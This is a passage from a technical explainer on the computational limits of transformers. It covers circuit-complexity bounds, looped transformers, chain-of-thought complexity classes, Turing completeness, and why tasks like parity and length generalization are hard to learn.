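where H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d is the length of each head's vectors, and p is the number of bits per number. With one more layer the task becomes easy, and a very small model can do it.

The exponent on the right shrinks extremely fast as layers are added. For a model with 32 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 65,536. If that model has one layer, the theorem applies only to inputs of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. With two layers, the minimum rises to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The result matters to theorists because it proves a limit without relying on any conjecture, but it does not predict failure on any input a real model could receive.

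The proof also depends on the one-way flow of information in decoders. An encoder, in which every position can use the whole text, needs only about log L layers for the same task. Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable limit for encoders would bring a breakthrough in circuit complexity, which may explain why nobody had proved one.

Binghui Peng says in Quanta Magazine that larger models can solve harder problems, but that the problems become hard again if they grow too. The article's own summary of the result, that some such problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs", is too strong. Chen and colleagues also prove that even a one-layer transformer can do all L lookups if it may write down L intermediate steps.

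### Cups at real input sizes

The TC0 bound applies to the cup problem only when the list of rearrangements is long enough, which can mean very long. Merging the rearrangements in pairs, which puts the problem in NC1, takes 10 rounds for 1,000 rearrangements and only 20 for a million. Each merge needs only a lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, because five cups have 120 possible orders.

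Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how a transformer can do this. Their construction needs

4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 45 layers for 1,000 rearrangements and 85 for a million. Conversely, 32 layers are enough for 64 rearrangements, and 80 layers are enough for about 262,000. (The paper itself gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.) If each rearrangement is one token, an 80-layer model could in principle track the cups through a text that fills a 256,000-token window. For a model that deep, the theorem that rules out the cup problem in general rules out almost nothing that anyone could type in.

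This only means that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 entries, using the 60 rearrangements of five items that consist of an even number of swaps. For each depth, they recorded how far into a list the best model remained at least 95% accurate. The results fit the formula

layers ≈ 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

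so the deepest models, with 24 layers, managed roughly 300 rearrangements, and 1,000 would take about 32 layers. The number of layers per doubling was close to the theoretical 4. Extra width helped much less. At six layers, doubling the length of the vectors added only about seven rearrangements, which agrees with their proof that a model of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in n. These models had practised nothing but this one task, however, so the experiment does not show that a general language model has learned to merge in pairs.

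### When depth grows with the input

Developers can handle longer inputs by running the same block of layers more times instead of building a deeper model. Researchers call this a looped or universal transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that one fixed set of weights can track the cups through a list of any length n if the model repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and finishes with nine more layers. This comes to 89 layers for 1,000 rearrangements and 169 for a million, which is more than the other construction needs because the weights can't be tailored to each round. The TC0 bound does not apply because the number of layers grows with n.

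Looped transformers can also decide whether a network contains a route from one point to another, even if some links run only one way. The method is again a kind of doubling, in which the model first records which points are one link apart, then at most two, then four, and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that an ordinary transformer with 32 layers could do this for networks of up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion. This is less practical than it sounds, because the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a network of n points. For 128 points that is about 2.1 million tokens, roughly eight times what a 256,000-token window can hold.

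### Problems without a known shortcut

Theorists do not expect such a shortcut for problems complete for P, though these can look much like problems that have one. Suppose a prompt lists rules such as "if A, then B", and the question is whether Z follows from A. This is the route problem again, with facts as points and rules as one-way links, so doubling works. But if rules may have two conditions, as in "if A and B, then C", the problem becomes complete for P.

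Doubling works for the cups because half of a list, however long, has the same effect as one of 120 rearrangements. For one-condition rules, a table of which fact leads to which other is enough. With two-condition rules, the effect of part of a derivation depends on which facts are already available, and m facts have 2^m combinations, too many for a table when m is large.

NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers whose depth grows at that rate cannot solve P-complete problems either, unless NC equals P. Like the claim about the cups, this depends on an unproved assumption, although a different one. If NC equals P, some unknown method converts every efficient step-by-step computation into a shallow parallel one, which would astonish most theorists.

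The obvious method for two-condition rules is to go through them repeatedly, adding any new facts that follow each time. In the worst case each round adds only one fact, so a thousand rules can take a thousand rounds. Many rule lists people write need far fewer rounds, and a single pass through the model may well be enough for them. For lists that need many rounds, there is no known general method that lets an 80-layer model answer at once. The model would need more serial depth, which it could get, for example, by writing down the facts it has derived so far.

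## Theorems about a transformer that writes intermediate steps

A model that writes down its results and rereads them can continue a computation beyond the depth of a single pass. For example, a thousand rounds of derivation with the two-condition rules take about a thousand notes. In general, how much this helps depends on how many steps the model can write.

Theorists write CoT(r) for the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer solves by writing about r tokens before its answer. Here r is a step budget such as log n or n², and "about" allows for a constant factor. TIME(r) is the class of problems that a Turing machine, the simple step-by-step computer that Turing defined in the 1930s, solves in about r steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that

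TIME(r) ⊆ CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r² + n²)

if one ignores logarithmic factors on the right. So a transformer with r tokens can do anything a Turing machine does in r steps, and a Turing machine can imitate those r tokens in roughly r² + n² steps.

### Five cups, one shuffle at a time

The cups are the easiest case. Suppose they start in the order ABCDE. The first shuffle swaps places 1 and 2, so the model writes a token for BACDE. The second swaps places 2 and 3, so it writes the token for BCADE. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so 120 different tokens are enough for these notes. After writing the token for the last shuffle, the model writes one more, which is "yes" if the cups are back in the order ABCDE, so a list of n shuffles takes n + 1 tokens.

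To write a note, the model needs the previous note and the next shuffle. The previous note is the last token of its input, and a feed-forward network can combine it with the shuffle using a table of 14,400 entries. Finding the right shuffle is harder. Before the model writes note 7, an attention head has to pick out shuffle 7, which means comparing counts from two places in the text. But attention computes averages, so a count of 7 appears as 7/20 at position 20 and 7/50 at position 50.

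Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization. The model stores the pair (7/20, 1/20) at one position and (7/50, 1/50) at the other. Both pairs point in the same direction as (7, 1), so they are identical after rescaling. The dot product of two rescaled vectors is as large as possible exactly when their counts are equal, and attention can use that to find the match.

The same number of layers is enough for a thousand shuffles or a million, whereas a single pass needs more layers as the list grows. The method also works for every other problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once from left to right.

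In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on lists of rearrangements of five items. Without notes, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five answers. With notes, the models solved the task well. Because notes also give a model more information during training, the researchers trained control models that had to predict all the partial results but could not reread them. These models did not solve the task well either, which suggests that rereading matters and not only the extra information.

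### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that is over one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. At each step it reads the symbol under the head. A table then determines which symbol it writes there, which state it enters, and whether the head moves left or right.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. No token contains the whole tape, so the transformer has to work out what is under the head from the record of past steps:

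1. It adds up all the past moves, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. The sum is the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was at the same position.
3. It reads from that step's token which symbol the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there before, the cell still has its original content.
4. A feed-forward network looks up the state and the symbol in the machine's table and produces the next token.

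Suppose the head starts at cell 0. The machine writes 1 and moves right, writes 0 and moves right, then writes 1 and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is over cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when the machine wrote 0, so the symbol under the head is 0.

The search in the second part uses the same matching of counts as the cups, plus a small bonus for later steps so that the most recent visit gets the highest score. The construction assumes an idealized transformer in which attention is split equally among only the best-matching positions, a position cannot attend to itself, and the model can apply layer normalization to a chosen part of a vector. The number of bits needed for each value inside the model grows with the logarithm of the total length of the text.

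The other half of the bound comes from counting the steps a Turing machine needs to imitate the transformer. The machine runs n + r passes, and in each pass it compares the current position with at most n + r earlier ones. For 1,000 input tokens (n) and 1,000 notes (r), that is at most 4 million comparisons per attention head. Each comparison involves only short numbers, so it adds only logarithmic factors.

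### What each budget buys

Letting the model write about log n tokens adds almost nothing in theory. Suppose n is 1,000 and the model may write ten tokens, each "yes" or "no". There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and Li and colleagues point out that a circuit can test all of them in parallel. For each sequence, it checks whether every token is the one the model would have written after the preceding tokens. Exactly one sequence passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows from it. This circuit is polynomially larger than the one for a single pass but only slightly deeper, so the problem is still in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser limit, logarithmic space, and knew of no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help.

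Ten tokens can still be useful to a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a sequence of ten tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible values. That number is polynomial in n, but nobody could build the circuit at that size. An 80-layer model that writes ten tokens can run a computation through as many as 800 layers.

With about n tokens, a transformer can solve the cups problem, which is outside TC0 if TC0 is smaller than NC1. It can't solve every problem in P, because a Turing machine can solve any problem in CoT(n) in at most about n² steps. For the same reason, n tokens are not enough to check sentences against every fixed set of grammar rules unless some program can do so in about n² steps, and no known method is that fast. With n² tokens, a transformer can follow the links in a network with one-way links, backing up at dead ends, to decide whether there is a route from one point to another.

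If the number of steps r is polynomial in the input length n, then r² + n² is too, so the lower and upper bounds are both polynomial time. Transformers with polynomially many steps therefore solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

| Step budget | What some transformer can solve | Example |
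|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Sorting a list |
| log n | Still only problems in TC0 | No known gain |
| n | Everything that takes a Turing machine n steps, but nothing that takes much more than n² | Five cups |
| n² | Everything that takes a Turing machine n² steps, but nothing that takes much more than n⁴ | Finding a route along one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Deriving facts from two-condition rules |
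| Unlimited | Everything a computer can solve | Running any program that stops |

Li and colleagues reach a similar result through circuits. Their transformer writes one token per gate, so a circuit with T gates takes about T tokens, however deep it is. The circuit can be deeper than the transformer because each written token is fed back in at the bottom layer and processed by all the layers again. This works only if the tokens record intermediate results. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

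Their theorem has no uniformity condition, so the weights may differ for every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's version uses the same weights throughout.

A polynomial number of steps can also be very large. A limit of n³ tokens allows a trillion tokens for a 10,000-token document, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably not feasible.

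### A slightly larger budget solves more problems

The two-way bound leaves a gap between r and r², so it does not show whether a model gains anything when its budget grows from n to, say, n^1.5. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, settled this. For every reasonable budget r ≥ n and every ε > 0, however small,

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that Turing machines solve strictly more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Combined with a loose form of the two-way bound, it gives

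CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r³) ⊊ TIME(r⁹) ⊆ CoT(r⁹)

So r⁹ steps are better than r steps, but this result is very coarse. To sharpen it, the researchers used padding, an old technique that lengthens an input with meaningless symbols. A budget is a function of the input length, so the same number of steps counts as a smaller budget when the input is longer.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a transformer could solve in n steps every problem that it can solve in n² steps, where n is the length of the input. If it solves a problem in n³ steps, an input of length 100 needs about a million steps.

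1. Add 1,000 stars to the input. (In general, an input of length m gets m^1.5 stars.) The padded input has about 1,000 symbols, and a million is about 1,000², so the transformer solves the padded problem within the square of its input length.
2. By the assumption, some other transformer solves the padded problem in a number of steps proportional to its length, which is about 1,000.
3. A third transformer can take the original input, write the 1,000 stars itself as part of its notes, and then continue as the transformer in step 2. It needs about 2,000 steps, well within 100² = 10,000.

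So n² steps would be as good as n³ steps, and therefore n steps would also be as good as n³. Repeating the argument raises the exponent to 5 and then to 9, which contradicts the coarse result. If the assumed gain is only from n to n^1.01, ten rounds are enough to reach the same contradiction. Most of the paper's work is building transformers that write and ignore the stars when they should.

Unlike the claim about the cups, this theorem needs no unproved assumption. It implies that a transformer that writes n^1.01 intermediate steps can solve some problem that no transformer with the same weights for all input lengths can solve in a single pass. The theorem does not separate TC0 from P, because a single pass of a fixed transformer does only about n² work, while TC0 allows circuits of any polynomial size. The problem could therefore still be in TC0.

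The theorem also does not identify a useful problem that needs the extra steps. Because of the constant factors, the advantage may appear only on very long inputs. Le and colleagues leave open whether a merely logarithmic increase in the budget helps, and whether a similar hierarchy exists below n steps.

### How many steps particular problems need

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved how long the chain of thought must be for a few problems. Parity, multiplication, finding a median and finding a route through a network all need a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to the size of the input. They also constructed chains whose lengths are within logarithmic factors of these minimums.

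The proof extends Hahn's argument that hard attention can't compute parity in one pass. Fixing some of the input symbols in the right way makes every number inside the model depend on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with the input length n. The answer of a model with L layers and H heads per layer that writes g intermediate steps then depends on at most about c × H × L × g of the remaining symbols. If g grows more slowly than n, those symbols can be fixed too, while most of the input stays free. The free symbols then no longer affect the model's answer, but they still affect the parity.

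If a machine with a fixed number of states can solve a problem in one reading of the input, a hard-attention transformer either solves it with no intermediate steps or needs a number of steps proportional to the input length n. Checking whether a list contains a swap, for example, takes no intermediate steps.

These limits do not carry over to softmax attention, since Chiang and Cholak's two-layer softmax transformer computes parity without intermediate steps. They may still be informative about trained models. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits and left out some of the intermediate steps, the models succeeded only if at least about every third step was kept. Two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote chains of steps at least proportional in length to the string.

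### Softmax and unlimited steps

A transformer that can write an unlimited number of intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine, so transformers with a chain of thought are Turing-complete. Earlier proofs of this all used some form of hard attention, which real models don't have. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention.

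Softmax always gives every position some attention, so it has difficulty picking out one exact cell of a tape. The researchers therefore simulated a counter machine, which has a few counters instead of a tape. Each instruction adds a fixed amount to the counters or checks whether one is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and they suit softmax because they only require it to compare quantities.

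The transformer writes a token for every instruction it carries out. Suppose a counter has gone up by 1 in five of the last forty tokens and down by 1 in another five. Attention computes each share as 5/40. Because the shares are equal, the model can tell that the counter is at zero without converting them back into counts.

The transformer also needs information about how far apart tokens are. Without it, this type of model could not even recognize palindromes, however many intermediate steps it wrote. The transformer also multiplies its attention scores by log n, which keeps attention focused when the input is long.

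Counters are a slow form of memory because storing the contents of 100 binary cells in one counter may require the machine to count up to 2¹⁰⁰ in small additions. The result therefore establishes what softmax transformers can compute with unlimited steps, but not that they match P with a polynomial number of steps. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) gives a much faster simulation that also works with softmax, provided that the attention weights round in a particular way.

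### Loops and hidden steps

Looped transformers extend their computation without writing anything. In this latent computation, the intermediate results are vectors inside the model rather than tokens.

Looped transformers and chain of thought have different strengths. Xu and Sato (2026) proved in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that a looped transformer can evaluate a circuit in a number of loops proportional to the circuit's depth, while their construction for chain of thought takes a number of tokens proportional to its size. Merging a thousand shuffles in pairs takes ten rounds (the depth) and 999 merges (the size). A looped model can do all the merges in a round at once, while a model that writes one result per token has to do them one after another. The looped model needs more width to do this, because its vectors must hold many results at once.

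More generally, looped transformers with (log n)^k loops solve exactly the problems in TC^k, the class solved by majority circuits of depth (log n)^k. A model that writes (log n)^k tokens instead can solve only problems in TC^(k−1), because a circuit can try all possible values of log n tokens at a time.

Xu and Sato also found that writing steps has an advantage over looping. Language models usually draw each token at random from the probabilities they compute. A model that writes its steps can use this randomness to estimate how many solutions a problem has, even when finding the exact number appears infeasible. The looped models in the comparison are deterministic, so the advantage might disappear if they could also draw random numbers.

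Zhou and Lu combine both methods by constructing transformers that carry out several steps of a Turing machine in loops before writing each token. With ten loops per token, a simulation that would take 1,000 tokens takes 100, and the model needs to look back over only a tenth as much text. The length of the visible chain is therefore a poor measure of how much serial computation such a model has done. The construction assumes that the input is already in the model's internal memory in a suitable form. Zhou and Lu also suggest that such models may be hard to train, because ordinary text prediction does not supervise the hidden steps.

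### External memory and code

All these theorems let the text grow without limit, but a real model has a maximum input length. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that such a model, if it also picks its tokens deterministically, is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states. That number is astronomically large but finite, so the model is not Turing-complete on its own.

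An external memory removes this limit. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a memory that it could read and write. The model then simulated a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine given its description. This machine has 15 states and two symbols, so the model had to handle at most 30 situations. Prompts specified the action for each, without changing the model's weights.

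The setup needed outside software to interpret the model's output and manage the memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) treats this as a weakness and describes a version that doesn't need such software. The model's output serves as the memory, and the part of this long text that the model reads moves forward as it adds tokens to the end. The researchers wrote a single system prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule of a universal string-rewriting system correctly, and concluded that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer.

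In practice, people more often give a model a tool that runs code. For the cups, the model can write a short loop that applies each shuffle in turn, and the loop is the same length for ten shuffles or a billion. If the tool can read the list of shuffles from a file, the model writes the same number of tokens however long the list is. The lower bounds on steps therefore limit only a model without a code tool. But someone still has to come up with the program, and the computer that runs it has its own limits.

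### Three meanings of "universal"

Researchers have called transformers universal in several of these results. The word can stand for three claims, which differ in what comes first, the model or the problem:

1. For each computable problem, some transformer solves it. The weights may differ from problem to problem.
2. One transformer solves each computable problem if it receives a suitable prompt. The weights stay the same, but the prompt differs from problem to problem.
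3. This trained model solves the problem as a user states it. Both the weights and the prompt are given.

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation proves that each problem has its own transformer. The transformer's weights encode the rules of the Turing machine for that problem, so a transformer that tracks cups can't check grammar. A user with a new problem would need a new transformer.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. They designed a small programming language for a machine with two tapes. Its instructions move a head, write a 0 or a 1, stop, or jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a given symbol. The prompt contains a program in this language, followed by the input. The transformer runs the program, writing each step in its chain of thought. Its vocabulary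 has 23 tokens. A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes this transformer about t × log t tokens, so it is nearly as fast as a transformer built for that one problem.

The transformer in the theorem can't have memorized the answers, because it has finitely many weights and there are infinitely many computable problems. The prompt can't list them either, because a prompt is finite and most problems have infinitely many possible inputs.

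However, the prompt must contain the procedure. This transformer could not process the sentence "Do these cups end in their original order?" because it has no tokens for English words. This is almost the opposite of input universality, since the transformer can solve every computable problem once somebody has programmed the solution but cannot accept any problem as people usually state it.

A guarantee that a suitable prompt exists can also be of little use. Qiu and colleagues' transformer can be given a prompt for a program that prints "yes" or a prompt for one that prints "no". One of these prompts makes it correctly answer whether P equals NP, but the theorem doesn't help anyone find out which one.

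The experiments with Flan-U-PaLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro show that a trained model can serve as the single transformer that runs any program, at least if it never makes a mistake and has enough memory. They aren't evidence that such models solve problems as users state them, because the user still has to supply the program. An ordinary processor would run the same program far faster.

No theorem in this section proves that a trained model solves problems as users state them. That requires finding a procedure and carrying it out. The positive results address only carrying it out, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. The impossibility results apply more directly to trained models, because if no transformer of a given type can solve a problem within some budget, no trained model of that type can.

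### Does "general-purpose reasoner" mean "Turing-complete"?

Butoi, Chan and colleagues (2024) complain in *Computational Expressivity of Neural Language Models* that people call language models general-purpose reasoners without defining the term. They argue that computer science already has a definition, and that a "fair rephrasing" of the claim is that language models are Turing-complete.

This proposal replaces a vague claim with one that mathematicians can prove or refute. It also captures a real requirement, because a system whose computation can't grow with the problem will fail on large enough instances of many problems. By this test, a transformer that must answer immediately is not a general-purpose reasoner, but it may be one if it can write unlimited intermediate steps.

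Turing-completeness is too weak a definition of general problem-solving ability. Qiu and colleagues' transformer is Turing-complete, yet it can't work on a problem until someone has done the hard part, which is working out what to do. A new laptop with no software would also be Turing-complete if it had unlimited memory. Most people who call a language model a general-purpose reasoner mean that it works out what to do by itself, which is much closer to solving a problem as a user states it.

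Taken literally, the definition is also too strong. No physical device has unlimited memory, so a person with a finite supply of paper would fail the test too. We could instead ask what a system could do with more memory, as people do when they call laptops Turing-complete, but then the definition includes laptops again. Another problem is that Butoi and colleagues present Turing completeness as a claim about expressivity, while the people they criticize are usually talking about a particular trained model.

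### What no budget buys

Letting a transformer write more intermediate steps never makes an undecidable problem decidable. Each pass of a transformer is ordinary arithmetic, so a computer program can imitate the whole chain of thought. If a chain of thought could solve the halting problem, a program could too, and no program can. Loops, external memory and code tools don't change this, because a program can imitate them as well. Some undecidable problems are about language models themselves, such as the task Butoi and colleagues mention of finding the text to which a given model assigns the highest probability.

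Other problems are decidable but have no efficient solution. Deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n × n board, for example, provably takes exponential time. Suppose a problem takes a Turing machine at least 2ⁿ steps. By the two-way bound, r² + n² must then be at least about 2ⁿ, so the model needs roughly

r ≈ 2^(n/2) tokens

At n = 100, that is about 10¹⁵ tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens per second would need more than 350,000 years. Doubling the number of tokens would let it handle inputs only about two symbols longer.

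If P ≠ NP, a transformer limited to a polynomial number of intermediate steps cannot solve every instance of a problem such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. As before, this concerns only the worst case.

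## What transformers can learn, as opposed to what they can express

The theorists who proved that transformers with a chain of thought can solve every problem in P chose the weights by hand, but developers have to find weights by training. They measure a model's error on examples as a number called the loss, compute how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent.

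Training can fail to find weights that solve a task even when such weights exist. The loss may be flat almost everywhere, so its gradient doesn't show how to change the weights. The good weights may also lie in a region so narrow that ordinary training steps skip over it. Or training may stop at weights that are perfect on the training examples but wrong on longer inputs, because many settings of the weights give the same answers on short inputs. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) mentions a rugged loss landscape as one possible reason why a transformer that is large enough for a task still fails to learn it.

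### Why parity is hard to learn

Chiang and Cholak's hand-written transformer computes parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s) in a single pass. Trained transformers have difficulty computing parity on long strings, and what they learn on short strings doesn't generalize to longer ones. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running state, learn parity easily.

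Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the difficulty to average sensitivity. This is the number of bits in a string that would change the correct answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, because every flip changes the answer. For deciding whether most bits are 1, it grows like the square root of n and is about 8 for 100 bits. For deciding whether the first bit is 1, it is always 1.

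Suppose a transformer answers +1 or −1, and someone nudges all its weights by a tiny amount in a random direction. Hahn and Rofin proved that, on long enough inputs,

average squared change in the output ≥ s/n − e

where s is the average sensitivity and e is an error term that becomes negligible in wide models. For parity, s/n is 1. A change of that size is what one would see if every answer faded to 0, halfway between yes and no. So however small the nudge, a transformer that computes parity loses the answer once the input is long enough. For the other two questions, s/n shrinks towards zero and the theorem predicts no such fragility.

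This happens because attention averages over the input, so a single bit in a long input has little influence. For that bit to affect the output, the model has to magnify its influence with large weights or layer normalization, which also magnifies small errors in the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) identifies a related source of fragility in the feed-forward network. Turning a count of 1s into "odd" or "even" requires a function that alternates up and down with each additional 1 and therefore has high curvature.

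Hahn and Rofin also trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. They measured the sharpness of each solution, meaning how much a small change to the model's weights changes its output. Sharpness rose steadily with string length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for the less sensitive functions. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, as one would expect if training had reached a narrow minimum of the loss.

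A chain of thought removes the problem. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays constant. The sharpness was still low at a length of about 300. Amiri and colleagues point out that intermediate steps help real transformers with parity even though parity is in TC0, where in theory no steps are necessary. The constant sensitivity of each step explains why they help, which the complexity theorems do not.

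The theorem covers only encoders, and it describes the loss landscape around a solution, not the path that training takes. It also doesn't give the input length at which training will start to fail. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labelled at random, the models filled in the rest with a less sensitive function than the true one. This preference for insensitive functions causes errors on random labels, but it may help on ordinary data, where changing one word usually doesn't change the answer.

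### Problems that give no partial credit

Now suppose only 10 of 100 bits count towards the parity, and the model has to learn which ones from examples. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of 10. A model that has found nine of the ten positions still gets only half the answers right, the same as guessing, so its accuracy gives no sign that it is close.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) generalized this observation in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a tally of how often each token occurs in the input, give a usable clue to the answer. ("Usable" means that the clue shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial in the input length.) In the example the degree is 10, because any nine bits plus the tally reveal essentially nothing. In ordinary parity, where all the bits count, the tally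 alone settles the answer, so the globality degree can't explain why that task is hard. Explaining that requires Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity argument.

Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the links of a network that is either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each, and the question is whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 within 100,000 training steps, each with 512 fresh examples. The number of steps needed rose roughly exponentially with n, and models with 25 and 85 million weights showed the same pattern. Yet at n = 7 the network has only 14 points, and the doubling method covers a distance of 7 in three rounds.

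On networks with randomly drawn links, by contrast, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it had learned a shortcut, such as guessing "connected" when the two points have many links. A model can therefore score well on random networks without having learned to follow a path.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from random weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove the "only if" part for a version of the cycle task with either one ring or three, where gradient descent does no better than guessing even if the model's size and training time grow polynomially in n.

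Intermediate steps remove the barrier if the training examples include suitable ones. The negative result still holds if training scores only the final answer and the model has to devise its own steps. Writing out running parities lowers the degree to 2, and following the ring point by point lowers it to 3. Small transformers trained with these steps learned both tasks easily.

They did not necessarily learn a general method, though. Abbe and colleagues trained a model to follow paths of 6 links in a network of 24 points, then tested it on paths of 12 links in networks of the same size. It was perfect on paths like those in training but failed on the longer ones. It handled the longer paths after the researchers changed the format so that the model had access only to the question and its latest note at each step. With similar formats, models trained on parity of up to 30 bits worked on 50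 to 55 bits, and models trained on 4-digit additions worked on up to 26 digits, although the addition result required an unnatural way of writing the input. In each case the researchers knew the procedure and designed the notes around it.

### What chain of thought guarantees on longer problems

Length generalization means solving instances longer than any seen in training. It matters for any claim of generality because training can cover only finitely many lengths. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked for which problems length generalization can be guaranteed in a transformer with a chain of thought.

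They used an idealized model of learning from earlier work by Xinting Huang and colleagues. For each training length n, the learner picks a transformer that correctly predicts every next token in all worked solutions of up to n tokens. Among these, it favours simple transformers, in which the interaction between two positions depends only on the distance between them and specific positional links don't reach far. Learning succeeds if, from some training length onward, the chosen transformer is also correct at the longer test lengths.

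This learner succeeds on every problem that a program in a small language called C-RASP can solve. These programs count how many earlier tokens have some property, add and compare counts, and look at tokens a fixed distance back. In experiments, transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program and to fail on tasks that don't.

Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program solves a yes-or-no problem with a chain of thought of any length, the problem is in TC0. The proof splits the work between two parties, Alice, who has the input, and Bob, who writes the chain of thought.

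1. Bob's program uses the input only through a fixed number of counts and the last few tokens. Alice can send him these and nothing else.
2. Suppose there are three counts and the input has 1,000 tokens. Each count is at most 1,000, so there are about a billion possible combinations, or roughly n³ in general.
3. Each combination leads Bob to one final answer, however long he writes.
4. A circuit can therefore compute the counts in fixed depth and look up Bob's answer in a table of polynomial size.

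The bottleneck is how much of the input gets into the notes, and not how much computation the notes can do. Jiang and colleagues had shown that programs of the same kind can carry out any computation if the input consists of a single repeated letter. That sounds like a contradiction, but such an input has only one property, its length. The table then needs just one entry per length, even if working out that entry took an enormous computation. (This uses TC0 without the uniformity condition, since the table may contain anything.)

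Tracking five cups is different because the result depends on the order of the shuffles, which a few counts don't preserve. If non-uniform TC0 is smaller than NC1, as theorists believe, no C-RASP program can track the cups, even with a chain of thought. In that case, the same learning model predicts that transformers will fail to generalize to longer sequences of shuffles. Yet the cups were the easiest case to express, needing only one note per shuffle.

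The prediction covers models with absolute position encodings or none, and Kraus and colleagues expect it to hold for the rotary encodings that many language models use. The theorem guarantees only that, for some choice of test lengths, the learner fails at infinitely many training lengths. Those test lengths could be far more than double the training length, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful generalization over a limited range.

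### Signposts and records of changes

Transformers have trouble learning two operations in the usual simulation of a Turing machine, copying and retrieving the latest value. To copy a long text, a model has to find its place in the original after every token, which is hard when the text repeats itself because several places look alike. To retrieve the latest value, it has to find the most recent symbol in a tape cell that may have held many, and counting past symbols doesn't show which came last.

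Kraus and colleagues solve the copying problem with signposts, which are unique tokens that label input positions and tape cells. The model can then refer to a cell by its label. Longer inputs need more labels, so the alphabet has to grow.

For retrieval, the notes record changes instead of values. Suppose cell 7 starts with a 0, and the notes later contain three entries for it: 0 to 1, 1 to 0, and 0 to 1. For each symbol, the model computes

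balance = 1 if the cell started with it + changes into it − changes out of it

For the symbol 1 this gives 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and for the symbol 0 it gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The current symbol is always the one with balance 1, so the model can find it by counting, without identifying which entry came last.

With both devices, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length, which restores Turing completeness. The notes take four tokens per machine step, plus output tokens at most proportional to the running time and input length. During training, the numbering starts at a random point so that the model learns labels that short inputs would otherwise never reach. A real model has a maximum input length, so it needs only finitely many labels, and 128,000 would be enough for a window of 256,000 tokens.

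### Experiments with the two formats

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 25 million weights on problems of up to 30 steps or symbols, then tested them on problems of up to 60. They compared ordinary notes with the new formats.

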